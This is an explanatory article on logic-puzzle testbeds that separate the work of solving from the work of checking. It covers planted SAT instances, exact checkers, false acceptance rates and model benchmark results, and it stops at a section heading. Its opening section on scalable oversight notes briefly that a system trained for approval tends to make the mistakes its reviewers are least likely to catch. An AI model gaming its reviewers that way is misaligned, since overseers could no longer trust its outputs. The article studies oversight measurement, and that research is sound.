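# Puzzle testbeds that separate the difficulty of solving from the difficulty of checking

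## Solving a puzzle and checking its answer

A puzzle testbed is a supply of computer-generated logic puzzles that researchers use to measure the ability to find a correct answer separately from the ability to judge whether someone else's answer is correct. Typical puzzles are Boolean satisfiability, Sudoku and graph colouring. Solving one can take a lot of search, but a short program can check any proposed solution in a single pass. An instance is a single puzzle, such as one partly filled Sudoku grid. The solver is the model or program that proposes an answer, and the checker is the model, person or program that accepts or rejects it.

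One use for such testbeds is in AI safety. As AI systems improve, people have to judge work that they could not have produced themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. In that situation, neither the supervisor nor anyone else has a straightforward way to be certain that a given decision is right, so nobody can count the supervisor's mistakes. A method of oversight that accepts a third of all wrong answers may therefore look the same as one that accepts none.

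A reviewer's approval is a poor substitute for a count of correct answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on it, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. On some fuzzy tasks human judgement is systematically flawed, so approval does not indicate correctness. Training can make this worse, because a system that learns to win approval will tend to make the mistakes its reviewers are least likely to catch. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes one partial way to manage without known answers. Specialists who cannot name the right answer rule out wrong ones, and enough of these exclusions give an unbiased estimate of a system's accuracy. However, the estimate applies only across many answers, and it still relies on the specialists'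 exclusions being sound.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. What is known about these protocols comes from experiments, which need some way to score the supervisor afterwards. Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable AI assistant and a set of exam and reading-comprehension questions whose answers were already on file, which allowed the people's choices to be scored. The assisted participants beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points on both question sets, and beat their own unassisted scores by up to 36 points.

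Puzzles give an experimenter more control than exam questions. People have to write exam questions and settle the answers, and an experimenter cannot easily make a question twice as hard to answer while leaving it just as easy to mark. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists constraint-based puzzles, short mathematics problems and executable code among the tasks where some instances have deterministic checks that take little compute. An exact checker is a program that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. An experimenter can withhold it from the supervisor and use it later for marking.

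### A formula with six clauses

In Boolean satisfiability, each variable is either true or false. A clause joins several variables, or their negations, with "or", so it is true if at least one of them is true. A formula joins clauses with "and", so it is true only if every clause is true. The puzzle is to find values for the variables that make the formula true, or to establish that no such values exist. Researchers call a formula SAT if such values exist and UNSAT if they don't.

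The table below shows six clauses over four variables, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Suppose a solver proposes that *a* and *d* are false and that *b* and *c* are true. The right-hand column lists the entries that this assignment makes true.

| Clause | True entries under the proposed assignment |
|---|---|
| 1. *a* or *b* or not *c* | *b* |
| 2. *a* or not *b* or not *d* | not *d* |
| 3. *a* or *c* or *d* | *c* |
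| 4. not *a* or *b* or *d* | not *a*, *b* |
| 5. not *a* or not *c* or not *d* | not *a*, not *d* |
| 6. *b* or *c* or not *d* | *b*, *c*, not *d* |

Every row has at least one true entry, so the assignment is a solution. The check was mechanical and took at most 18 look-ups, three for each clause. Rejecting a wrong answer is just as mechanical. Setting all four variables to true satisfies every clause except clause 5, which has no true entry, so that assignment is not a solution.

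Finding a solution can mean searching through all the possible assignments. Four variables with two values each allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 assignments, four of which satisfy this formula. A naive search that starts with every variable false and counts upwards in binary, changing *d* fastest, finds a solution on the seventh try. A different order could try all twelve failing assignments first. If the formula were UNSAT, the search would have to try all 16.

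At this size the difference hardly matters. But exhaustive search over *n* variables can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> tries, as the applied mathematician John D. Cook notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), so each added variable doubles the work. With 100 variables and 400 three-entry clauses, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> assignments to try, while checking one takes at most 1,200 look-ups.

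Cook adds that a solver can often do better than exhaustive search on a particular problem, as the small formula shows. Suppose *b* is false. If *a* is true, clause 4 forces *d* to be true, clause 6 then forces *c* to be true, and clause 5 fails. If *a* is false, clause 1 forces *c* to be false, clause 6 forces *d* to be false, and clause 3 fails. These two contradictions rule out all eight assignments in which *b* is false, so *b* must be true. Practical SAT solvers work by chains of forced choices like these, with much better bookkeeping.

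### Sudoku and graph colouring

A standard Sudoku instance is a grid of 81 cells, some of them already filled. The solver must fill the rest so that each row, each column and each of the nine three-by-three boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. The checker tests these 27 groups of nine cells and then confirms that the original digits are still in place. Without that last step, it would accept any valid grid as the answer to every puzzle. If 51 cells start out empty, there are more than 10<sup>48</sup> ways to fill them with digits, though sensible solvers don't try them one by one.

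A graph colouring puzzle consists of a set of points, lines joining some pairs of points, and a small set of colours. The solver colours each point so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Exam timetabling has this form when the points are exams, the colours are time slots, and a line joins two exams that share a student. With 20 points and three colours, there are about 3.5 billion ways to colour the points, but if the graph has 40 lines, the checker makes only 40 comparisons.

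These puzzles are harder to solve than to check, but that isn't true of all tasks. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses Sudoku as a prime example of a task that is slow to solve and trivial to check, but also lists tasks that are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as doing the addition, and checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has argued that checking is easier for a wide range of work, but evidence from puzzles alone cannot show whether he is right.

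### NP, certificates and witnesses

A certificate is any text that lets a checker confirm a claim without solving the puzzle. These puzzles belong to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" here mean polynomial, meaning that the certificate's length and the number of checking steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the instance. For the question "does this formula have a satisfying assignment?", a satisfying assignment is a certificate. A certificate that is itself a solution, such as an assignment or a full colouring, is called a witness.

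The definition of NP guarantees a short certificate for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. A claim that a formula is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) is therefore harder to check, because there is no satisfying assignment to show.

It also matters whether a solver must give a witness, meaning an actual solution, or only a verdict on whether one exists. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from 25 problems of this kind and requires models to produce a witness, because a model can guess "yes" or "no" without reasoning.

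A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. The translation from graph colouring to satisfiability uses one variable for each pairing of a point with a colour, such as "point 7 is red". For each point, a clause requires that it be red, green or blue. For each line and each colour, a clause requires that at least one of the line's two ends not have that colour. The 20-point graph becomes a formula with 60 variables and 140 clauses, and any satisfying assignment gives a legal colouring. If the assignment gives a point two colours, either will do. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for colouring, and for everything else in NP.

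Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, where P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin posed it independently in 1971. It remains open even though OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long such formulas must take to solve, as Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Nobody has proved that any problem in NP is as hard as it appears. The apparent difficulty may reflect only the programmer's lack of ingenuity, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP*.

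Researchers can build testbeds without first answering this question, because an experiment only needs a gap between the work done by a particular solver and the work done by a particular checker. They can measure that gap directly.

### Three meanings of "hard"

The word "hard" causes trouble in this literature because it has at least three uses.

In complexity theory, difficulty describes how the work needed to solve a whole class of problems grows with size in the worst case. Calling satisfiability NP-complete is a claim of this kind, and it doesn't by itself tell us how hard a small instance is. The six-clause formula belongs to an NP-complete problem, yet a patient reader can solve it by hand. Large instances can be easy too. If every clause in a million-variable formula contains at least one variable without a "not", setting every variable to true solves it immediately. The theoretical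 result for Sudoku likewise concerns grids that grow without limit, so it doesn't establish how hard a fixed-size newspaper puzzle is.

People who build SAT-solving programs usually use "difficulty" more concretely, to mean how much work a specific program does on one instance. They may measure that work in seconds or in dead ends. The result depends on the program as much as on the puzzle. On the six-clause formula, a program that first tries *b* as false meets two dead ends, while one that starts with *b* true and then *a* true meets none.

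Evaluations of language models also measure difficulty by failure rate, the share of comparable instances that a given model gets wrong. Yang and colleagues set the parameters of their puzzles by hand, then calibrated a ten-level scale against model results so that models succeed on more than 90% of instances at level 1 and fewer than 10% at level 10. This scale is useful for ranking models, but it shifts as models improve and reflects failures that have little to do with search. On satisfiability problems, the researchers found that most of QwQ-32B's errors were formatting errors, mainly because the model reached its 7,500-token limit before it finished reasoning. Their examples of failed reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 include slips in hand calculation and guesses. A formula that is easy for a SAT-solving program can therefore be hard for a language model that works through it in prose.

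Solving difficulty is therefore meaningful only relative to a named solver or method, and the same is true of checking difficulty. Those 1,200 look-ups are trivial for a program, but a person or a language model reading the clauses one by one may well lose track of where they are.

### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

An exact checker makes no mistakes. Any other checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and these two errors need to be counted separately. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of language models as both solvers and checkers on satisfiability, Sudoku and seven other tasks. It calls the checker a "verifier" and uses the standard statistical names for the two rates,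 false positive rate and false negative rate.

A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between false rejections and false acceptances. If a solver gets 90 out of 100 answers right, a checker that accepts everything is also 90% accurate. Its false rejection rate is zero, but it is useless as a supervisor because its false acceptance rate is 100%. The two errors also have different consequences, since a false rejection usually wastes a good answer and prompts another attempt, while a false acceptance releases a wrong answer marked as correct.

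The six-clause formula has four solutions, so a checker that compares each answer with one stored solution will reject the other three. Lu and colleagues avoided this error by scoring satisfiability and Sudoku answers against the rules of the puzzle. A checker that tests every clause except clause 5 accepts all four solutions, but it also accepts two of the twelve wrong assignments, the ones that break only that clause. Its false acceptance rate is one in six if all twelve turn up equally often, and 100% if the solver's only mistakes are those two.

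## How puzzle instances are generated and graded

To create a puzzle, a researcher sets parameters, such as the number of variables and clauses. A generator program uses them to produce an instance, and a template inserts the instance into a written prompt. The model then answers, and an exact checker accepts or rejects the answer.

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, NPPC, around two functions that a programmer writes once for each of its 25 NP-complete problems. The first, `generate_instance`, takes the parameters and returns a puzzle with at least one solution. The second, `verify_solution`, takes a puzzle and a proposed answer and returns true or false, with a reason for any rejection. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for a round trip through a set of cities within a target length, the reason could be that the answer is not a tour or that the tour is too long.

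The prompt describes the problem, shows solved examples, presents the new instance and specifies a fixed answer format so that another short program can extract the answer. These steps can themselves cause failures. On one puzzle, DeepSeek-R1's output kept returning to the worked example's solution, with speculation that its own answer should look similar.

One of NPPC's design goals is "scaling over oversight", which means that checking must take little computation however hard the puzzles become. Yang and colleagues therefore chose NP-complete problems. They ruled out problems in P because a model that can run code could solve them directly. They also ruled out harder optimisation problems because no program can quickly confirm that an answer is the best one. "Scaling over oversight" resembles the term "scalable oversight" but has a much narrower meaning, since NPPC's checker is a program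 that contains all the rules rather than a fallible supervisor.

### Planting a solution

The cheapest way to guarantee that a puzzle has a solution is to choose the solution first and build the puzzle around it. Researchers call this planting. Take four variables again, and let the hidden assignment be *a* true, *b* false, *c* false and *d* true. The generator picks three variables at random, tosses a coin to decide whether to negate each one, and keeps the clause only if the hidden assignment makes at least one entry true. Seven draws might go like this:

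| Draw | Entries true under the hidden assignment | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *a* or *b* or not *c* | *a*, not *c* | yes |
| 2. not *a* or *b* or *d* | *d* | yes |
| 3. not *a* or *b* or *c* | none | no |
| 4. *a* or not *b* or *c* | *a*, not *b* | yes |
| 5. not *b* or *c* or *d* | not *b*, *d* | yes |
| 6. not *a* or not *c* or not *d* | not *c* | yes |
| 7. *a* or not *b* or *d* | *a*, not *b*, *d* | yes |

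The six surviving clauses form a formula that certainly has a solution, and nobody had to search for it. The procedure is just as simple with a million variables. It doesn't guarantee that the solution is unique, and this formula has five others, including the assignment that makes all four variables false.

Throwing away clauses like the third one biases the formula towards the hidden assignment. Any three variables allow eight patterns of negation, and the hidden assignment rules out only the one that makes all three entries false. Across the seven remaining patterns, each variable's entry agrees with the hidden assignment four times and disagrees three times, so an entry in a planted formula agrees with probability 4/7, or about 57%. In the table, 11 of the 18 surviving entries agree. Someone who counts how often each variable appears with and without "not", and follows the majority, gets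 *a*, *b* and *d* right and finds a tie on *c*, which leaves two assignments to test instead of 16.

This majority vote solves naively planted formulas in time proportional to the formula's length (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026, *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*). The vote needs enough clauses to be reliable. In a formula with 100 variables and 400 three-entry clauses, each variable appears 12 times on average. If a coin toss breaks ties, the vote sets a variable with 12 appearances correctly about 69% of the time, and one with 120 appearances about 94% of the time.

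Planting helps other methods too. WalkSAT is a program that starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips variables in clauses that are still false. In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore (2004) found that planted formulas are much easier for such programs than satisfiable formulas of similar size drawn at random without bias. They fixed this by hiding two opposite assignments at once. Each clause must then contain at least one true entry and at least one false one, which leaves six patterns and restores the balance between true and false entries.

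A year later Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, reported that WalkSAT could still solve those formulas in polynomial time. They went back to a single hidden assignment but more often drew clauses in which that assignment makes only one entry true. The other two entries in such a clause favor the opposite of the hidden values, so the right mix cancels the bias toward the hidden assignment, and a stronger mix biases the formula away from it.

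Researchers call a planting "quiet" if it suppresses the evidence of the hidden solution. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) gives a recipe for four-entry clauses in which 37.5% have one true entry, 37.5% have two, 12.5% have three and 12.5% have four. The average is exactly two true entries per clause, and pairs of entries show no pattern either, so a statistical attack has to look at entries three at a time. Ahmadi and colleagues extend quiet planting to several hidden solutions at chosen distances from one another. Their guarantee covers only methods that work from averages over many clauses. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations, can still solve their instances unless the generator adds a little noise.

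The obvious way to plant a known solution in a graph colouring puzzle is to colour the points at random and then add lines only between points of different colours. According to *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009), this leaves most properties of the random graphs unchanged.

Careless planting can make a testbed's puzzles easier than their size suggests. A model could score well on a long planted formula by counting "not"s, and the researcher would mistake the score for evidence of search.

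### Labelling with a solver

The alternative is to generate puzzles without planting a solution, then run a SAT solver, or a similar program for other puzzles, to find which have solutions. This avoids the planting bias and also supplies puzzles with no solution, which planting cannot do.

However, if the program fails to finish, the researcher has no label and must drop the instance, so the collection loses the puzzles that are hardest for the program. With planting, an experimenter can know the answer to a puzzle that no available program can solve, which is closer to the situation scalable oversight addresses. A planted solution is also easy to trust, because anyone can recheck it in one pass. Trusting an UNSAT label requires trusting that the program has no bugs, unless it also supplies a proof.

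### Accepting more than one answer

The planted formula above has six solutions, and a checker has to accept all of them. Recent testbeds arrange this in different ways.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) grades answers against the rules of the puzzle, not against the solution that the generator started from. Its 400 "environments", each a generator paired with a checker, supply training problems for language models. To make a Sudoku, the generator shuffles a solved grid by swapping rows and columns and relabelling digits, then blanks out random cells. The puzzle may have many completions, and the checker accepts any that obeys the rules. In another environment, the task is to find a path through a graph that visits every point once. The generator puts the points in a random order, adds links between consecutive points, and then adds random extra links.

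The path checker also gives partial credit. With 11 points, a path in which nine of the ten steps follow real links scores 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59. Partial credit may help a model learn, but only a score of 1 means the answer is correct. Each environment moves up a difficulty level once the model gets at least 90% of the current hardest level right. Training on all 400 environments raised a small model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing its original training with more than three times the computing power.

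*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses solving programs to list every solution in advance. It accepts any answer on the list and skips instances whose list is empty. The list also shows whether a solution is unique, which a rule check alone cannot do. Listing every solution is practical because the puzzles are small. The satisfiability formulas have three to eight variables, so each has at most 256 assignments to test. A rule check does not have this size limit because it tests only the submitted answer.

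Optimisation puzzles raise a different problem, because valid answers can differ in quality. *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers ten such tasks, including finding the shortest tour in the travelling salesman problem. A rule-based checker decides whether a tour is legal, and a heuristic program, which finds good tours but not necessarily the best, provides a benchmark for its length. Only the legality score comes from an exact check. The two scores can rank models differently. A small model that the researchers trained on these tasks gave legal answers 93.1% of the time, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 91.5%. On quality relative to the heuristic, with illegal answers counted as zero, it averaged 46.6% against o3's 76.9%.

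### Right verdicts without valid witnesses

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of 329 instances of 39 problem types, including graph colouring, Latin squares, scheduling puzzles and placing queens on a chessboard. A solving program labels each instance as solvable or unsolvable, and the researchers drop any that it cannot finish within an hour. The program labelled 228 instances (69.3%) solvable and 101 unsolvable. The model being tested must either give a solution or state that none exists.

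To grade a witness, the checker adds the model's values to the original puzzle as fixed facts and runs the solving program again. For the planted formula above, an answer that sets every variable to false adds four one-entry clauses: not *a*, not *b*, not *c*, not *d*. The answer is valid if the enlarged formula still has a solution. This method accepts any correct witness, and the program has little left to search because the values are fixed. However, the software for graph puzzles included a filter that accepted only one standard form of each graph, so valid graphs in other forms were rejected until the researchers bypassed it. For an answer of "no solution", the checker only compares the verdict with the label.

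Pati and colleagues tested 12 models, and the table gives percentages for seven of them. The first four columns of figures are for models working without tools, and the last is for models that could run Python code.

| Model | Right verdict | Accepted | Accepted, solution exists | Accepted, no solution exists | Accepted, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0 | 66.9 | 62 | 77 | 80.9 |
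| Grok 4.20 | 67.8 | 58.1 | 43 | 93 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 51.7 | 46 | 64 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 45 | 38 | 77.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.7 | 39.5 | 15 | 95 | 36.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 72.0 | 18.5 | 19 | 17 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.9 | 8.5 | 1 | 25 | 31.9 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 72.0% of instances, but the checker accepted only 18.5% of its answers. Pati and colleagues call this difference the witness gap and conclude that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing one. However, Sonnet's verdicts are weak evidence that it could tell solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones, because a model that always answered "a solution exists" would be right on 69.3% of instances. The published percentages imply that Sonnet gave that verdict on about 220 of the 228 solvable instances and backed it with a valid witness on 44.

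Answering "no solution" too readily can inflate the accepted score, because that answer needs no evidence. A model that always gave it would score 30.7%. GPT-OSS-120B scored more than twice as high as Sonnet overall but slightly lower on puzzles that have a solution, at 15% against 19%. Grok 4.20 came second overall but fell behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the solvable puzzles. Scores on the solvable puzzles alone are therefore a better way to compare models' ability to find solutions.

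The set-up also contributed to the low scores. Pati and colleagues included only instances that at least one of six frontier models had failed, so the results don't show how often models generally fail on puzzles of this size. On an easier set of 266 instances, those six models scored between 72.6% and 87.6%. Sonnet ran without extended thinking, the setting that lets it reason at length before answering. A limit of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) on each response cut many attempts short, including 128 of Opus 4.7's 329.

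### When the solver can run code

In a second test, the models could run Python for up to eight rounds per puzzle in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, which included standard SAT-solving programs. GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9% to 80.9% and Sonnet's from 18.5% to 70.5%, and the six frontier models gained 28 points on average. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 8.5% to 31.9%, but this gain doesn't reflect better solving. With tools, it got 96% of the unsolvable puzzles right and only 4% of the solvable ones, close to what it would score by answering "no solution" every time.

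A model that can run code can check a witness with a script of a few lines and find one by calling a SAT solver. At the sizes testbeds use, NP-completeness does little to keep puzzles hard for such a model. NPPC's hardest satisfiability setting has 80 variables and 80 clauses, which a modern SAT solver handles almost instantly. The median MathConstraint instance took the labelling program 2.52 seconds, while the sandbox allowed 15 seconds per call by default and up to 60. Yang and colleagues, who tested their models without tools, argue that code cannot make NP-complete puzzles trivial because no known tool solves them in polynomial time, but this argument applies to the worst case as puzzles grow.

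Once a model has such a program, much of the remaining work is translating the English puzzle into constraints the program can read. Models had to do this themselves because the sandbox blocked access to the benchmark's own encodings and checker. Models with tools were only slightly less accurate on puzzles that took the labelling program longer (the correlation was −0.14), which suggests that search was no longer the main obstacle. Even with Python available, GPT-5.5 submitted 44 invalid witnesses and Sonnet 70. A correct checking script would have caught them, but a model that misreads a rule is likely to repeat the mistake in its script.

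A testbed must therefore state which tools the solver and the checker each have. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a score reflects skill at search or skill at programming, and a comparison between a solver and a checker may only reflect that one of them could run code. The effect of tools also varies by model. Srivastava and colleagues report that, without tools, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5 but by 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

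The number of tool calls also affects the score. Pati and colleagues replayed their recorded runs and counted only answers the models had reached within four rounds instead of eight. Sonnet's score dropped from 70.5% to 33.7%. The models had not known about any limit, so a model that planned for four rounds might have done better.

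## Changing how hard a puzzle is to solve

Settings that make a puzzle harder to solve often also make its answers take longer to check. An experimenter who wants to change only one of these needs to know which settings do so. The table gives an example of each of five common settings. Candidates are the possible answers that an exhaustive search would try, and the last column gives the maximum work a program needs to check one proposed solution.

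| Setting | Example | Candidates | Work to check a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | From 50 to 100 variables, with four clauses per variable | From 2<sup>50</sup> to 2<sup>100</sup> | From 600 to 1,200 look-ups |
| Clause density | From 300 to 375 clauses, with 75 variables | 2<sup>75</sup> both times | From 900 to 1,125 look-ups |
| Given cells | From 30 to 24 given digits in a Sudoku | From 9<sup>51</sup> to 9<sup>57</sup> | 27 groups both times, with six fewer given digits to compare |
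| Partial assignment | Reveal 20 of 100 variables in a formula with 400 clauses | From 2<sup>100</sup> to 2<sup>80</sup> | 1,200 look-ups, plus 20 comparisons with the revealed values |
| Hidden structure | Rearrange 50 two-entry clauses | Depends on the number of variables | 100 look-ups both times |

The number of candidates is only a rough guide to solving difficulty, and two of the settings can greatly change the search without changing that number.

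### Size

Doubling the number of variables at a constant clause density doubles the work of checking a solution but squares the number of candidates. The gap between solving and checking therefore widens quickly as puzzles grow, so size is the obvious setting to adjust.

Some puzzles don't behave this way. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest answer has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, and the checker has to replay all of them. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work of writing out the answer and checking it.

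*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles, each with five or six levels of difficulty, and used exact checkers to grade the answers. All six models solved the satisfiability puzzles at levels 1 and 2. Most failed from level 3 onwards, while GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to 6. On graph colouring, the models did well up to level 3, and only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed accurate into the middle of the range.

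The researchers call these sudden drops "reasoning collapse". They hypothesize that a model carrying out a genuine algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. However, a formula they give for long answers suggests a simpler explanation, that a small, constant error rate is enough to produce a sudden drop. If a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right with 99% probability, independently of the others, it will finish a four-disk puzzle (15 moves) 86% of the time, a seven-disk puzzle (127 moves) 28% of the time, and a ten-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) about 0.003% of the time. The difficulty levels are also coarse, and a satisfiability level depends on both the number of variables and the number of clauses. The results therefore show where these six models fail but don't identify the parameter responsible.

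For a language model, a larger puzzle is also a longer text to read. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) separated length from difficulty by appending to each 50-clause formula a copy with new variable names. A solution to the first half also solves the second once the variables are renamed. The models nevertheless did significantly worse than on the original 50 clauses, and about as badly as on 100 distinct ones. Their written reasoning rarely used the repetition. Adding filler clauses about unrelated variables, which can be satisfied separately, also lowered scores on satisfiable formulas. Some of the models' trouble with large puzzles therefore comes from the length of the text rather than the difficulty of the search.

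### Clause density

Researchers usually study density with random 3-SAT formulas, which are made by drawing three-entry clauses at random without planting a solution. Almost all of these formulas have solutions at low densities, and almost none do at high densities. In large formulas the change is abrupt and comes at about 4.267 clauses per variable.

The average number of solutions gives a rough estimate of where the change occurs. A random assignment makes a three-entry clause true with probability 7/8, so a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses has 2<sup>*n*</sup> × (7/8)<sup>*m*</sup> solutions on average. This average falls below one at a density of about 5.19. The real threshold is lower because solutions are very unevenly spread among formulas. With 75 variables and 320 clauses, just above the threshold, formulas have about 10,000 solutions on average, but many have none.

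Typical search effort peaks near the threshold. Well below it, a formula has so many solutions that a program soon finds one. Well above it, the clauses are so restrictive that a few choices lead to a contradiction, so the program can rule out large parts of the search early. Near the threshold, solutions are scarce or absent, but a wrong choice may not produce a contradiction until the program has made many more choices. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) shows this easy-hard-easy pattern for MiniSat, a standard SAT solver, on formulas with 75 variables. The work of checking an assignment has no such peak because it grows with the number of clauses.

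Varying density is a poor way to test verdicts, because it also changes which verdict is usually right. Zhang and colleagues generated 320 formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most language models scored close to 100% at 3.5 and close to zero at 5 and above, because they called nearly everything satisfiable. Only GPT-5 even roughly followed the true pattern. Its share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as density rose, though later and more gradually than it should have. The prompt also asked the models how many branches and dead ends they had met. The branch counts they reported had no peak at the threshold, so a model's report of its own search can't replace a solver's log.

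Zhang and colleagues then removed this problem by testing formulas in pairs. They collected UNSAT formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0, and edited each one by changing one entry or deleting one clause until it became satisfiable. The two formulas in a pair look almost the same, and checking a proposed assignment takes almost the same work for both, but only one is satisfiable. A model scores on a pair only if it classifies both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy but a pair score of zero, while tossing a coin for each formula gives a pair score of about 25%.

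With 25 or more variables, the models not designed for extended reasoning mostly scored below 20% on pairs, although their accuracy stayed near 50%. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but the second figure is uncertain because only about a fifth of the runs at that size finished. GPT-5 still did well at 50 variables on 2-SAT, where every clause has two entries and a program can find the answer in polynomial time. This is consistent with search being the obstacle, but random 2-SAT formulas can also be much shorter, because they reach their threshold at only one clause per variable.

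### Given cells and partial assignments

Removing digits from a Sudoku barely changes how hard a solution is to check, but its effect on how hard the puzzle is to solve is less predictable. If the checker accepts any valid completion, as RLVE's does, then removing digits eventually makes the puzzle easier, because a solver given an empty grid can answer with any valid Sudoku it has memorized. A generator can prevent this by removing a digit only if the solution stays unique, but it then needs a solving program to confirm uniqueness.

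The position of the remaining digits matters too, so Utsho and colleagues describe a Sudoku's difficulty by the number of empty cells, how many digits remain possible in each, and how far a solving program has to backtrack. Their results don't show which of the three affects language models most. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro had isolated successes at level 1, and every model failed at the higher levels. Because nearly all of them failed even at level 1, the scale can't separate the models.

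The given digits of a Sudoku are a partial assignment, and a formula can be given one too. The experimenter reveals the values of some variables and asks the solver to find the rest. The checker tests the same clauses as before and confirms that the solver kept the revealed values. MathConstraint's checker relies on the extreme case, in which the model's answer fixes the value of every variable.

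Revealing the same number of variables can help by very different amounts. The six-clause formula in the first section has four solutions among 16 assignments. Revealing that *a* is true leaves three solutions among the eight remaining assignments, while revealing that *a* is false leaves one. Revealing that *b* is false leaves none, because *b* is true in every solution. The experimenter must therefore take revealed values from a known solution or have a solving program label the puzzle again.

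### Hidden structure with the same number of clauses

An experimenter can also keep the number of clauses fixed and change only how they connect. Es-sebbani and colleagues did this with 2-SAT, whose clauses work as chains of implications. The clause "not *x* or *y*" means that if *x* is true, *y* must be true. A formula is UNSAT exactly when, for some variable, assuming that it is true leads by such a chain to its being false, and assuming that it is false leads back to its being true. Four clauses are enough:

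- not *x* or *y*
- not *y* or not *x*
- *x* or *z*
- not *z* or *x*

If *x* is true, the first clause makes *y* true and the second makes *x* false. If *x* is false, the third makes *z* true and the fourth makes *x* true.

The researchers built longer versions of this cycle and several families of satisfiable formulas. In the linked family, each variable is either free or must be the same as, or the opposite of, a free variable. In the forced family, pairs of clauses such as "*x* or *a*" and "*x* or not *a*" fix some variables, and setting all the others to the same value satisfies the rest of the formula. In the bridge family, one group of clauses never uses "not" and another uses it on every variable. A single clause joining the groups rules out the obvious answer, which is to make the first group's variables true and the second's false.

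The table shows results for the two largest of the seven models, on formulas with about 50 clauses. Each percentage covers ten formulas in six wordings.

| Family | Qwen3-Next-80B: right verdict | Qwen3-Next-80B: valid witness | GPT-OSS-120B: right verdict | GPT-OSS-120B: valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction cycle (UNSAT) | 81.7 | none exists | 56.7 | none exists |
| Linked | 98.3 | 8.3 | 100 | 8.3 |
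| Forced | 100 | 76.7 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Bridge | 100 | 61.7 | 100 | 83.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B produced a valid witness for 98.3% of the forced formulas and 8.3% of the linked ones, though checking a witness takes about 100 look-ups in either case. Its verdicts on the satisfiable families were all correct, so scoring only the verdicts would not have shown this difference.

Smaller changes within a family also affected how well the models did. In linked formulas with 20 clauses, adding free variables made the models do worse, even though each free variable doubles the number of solutions. In contradiction cycles with 75 clauses, the models did better when one of the two chains was short than when the chains were similar in length, perhaps because a short chain is easier to follow. This chain-length effect was not consistent at other sizes.

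Presentation also affected performance. Shuffling the clauses changed performance in every family and improved it in the linked family. When a language model rewrote the clauses as short stories about spies, heists or detectives, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points. These changes don't affect an exact checker, which works on the underlying formula, but a person or a language model checking the answer would have to read the same stories.

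A program can solve any of these formulas in time proportional to the formula's length. Some families are harder than others for language models, but the harder ones require almost no extra work from a good 2-SAT program.

### Solver effort and model accuracy

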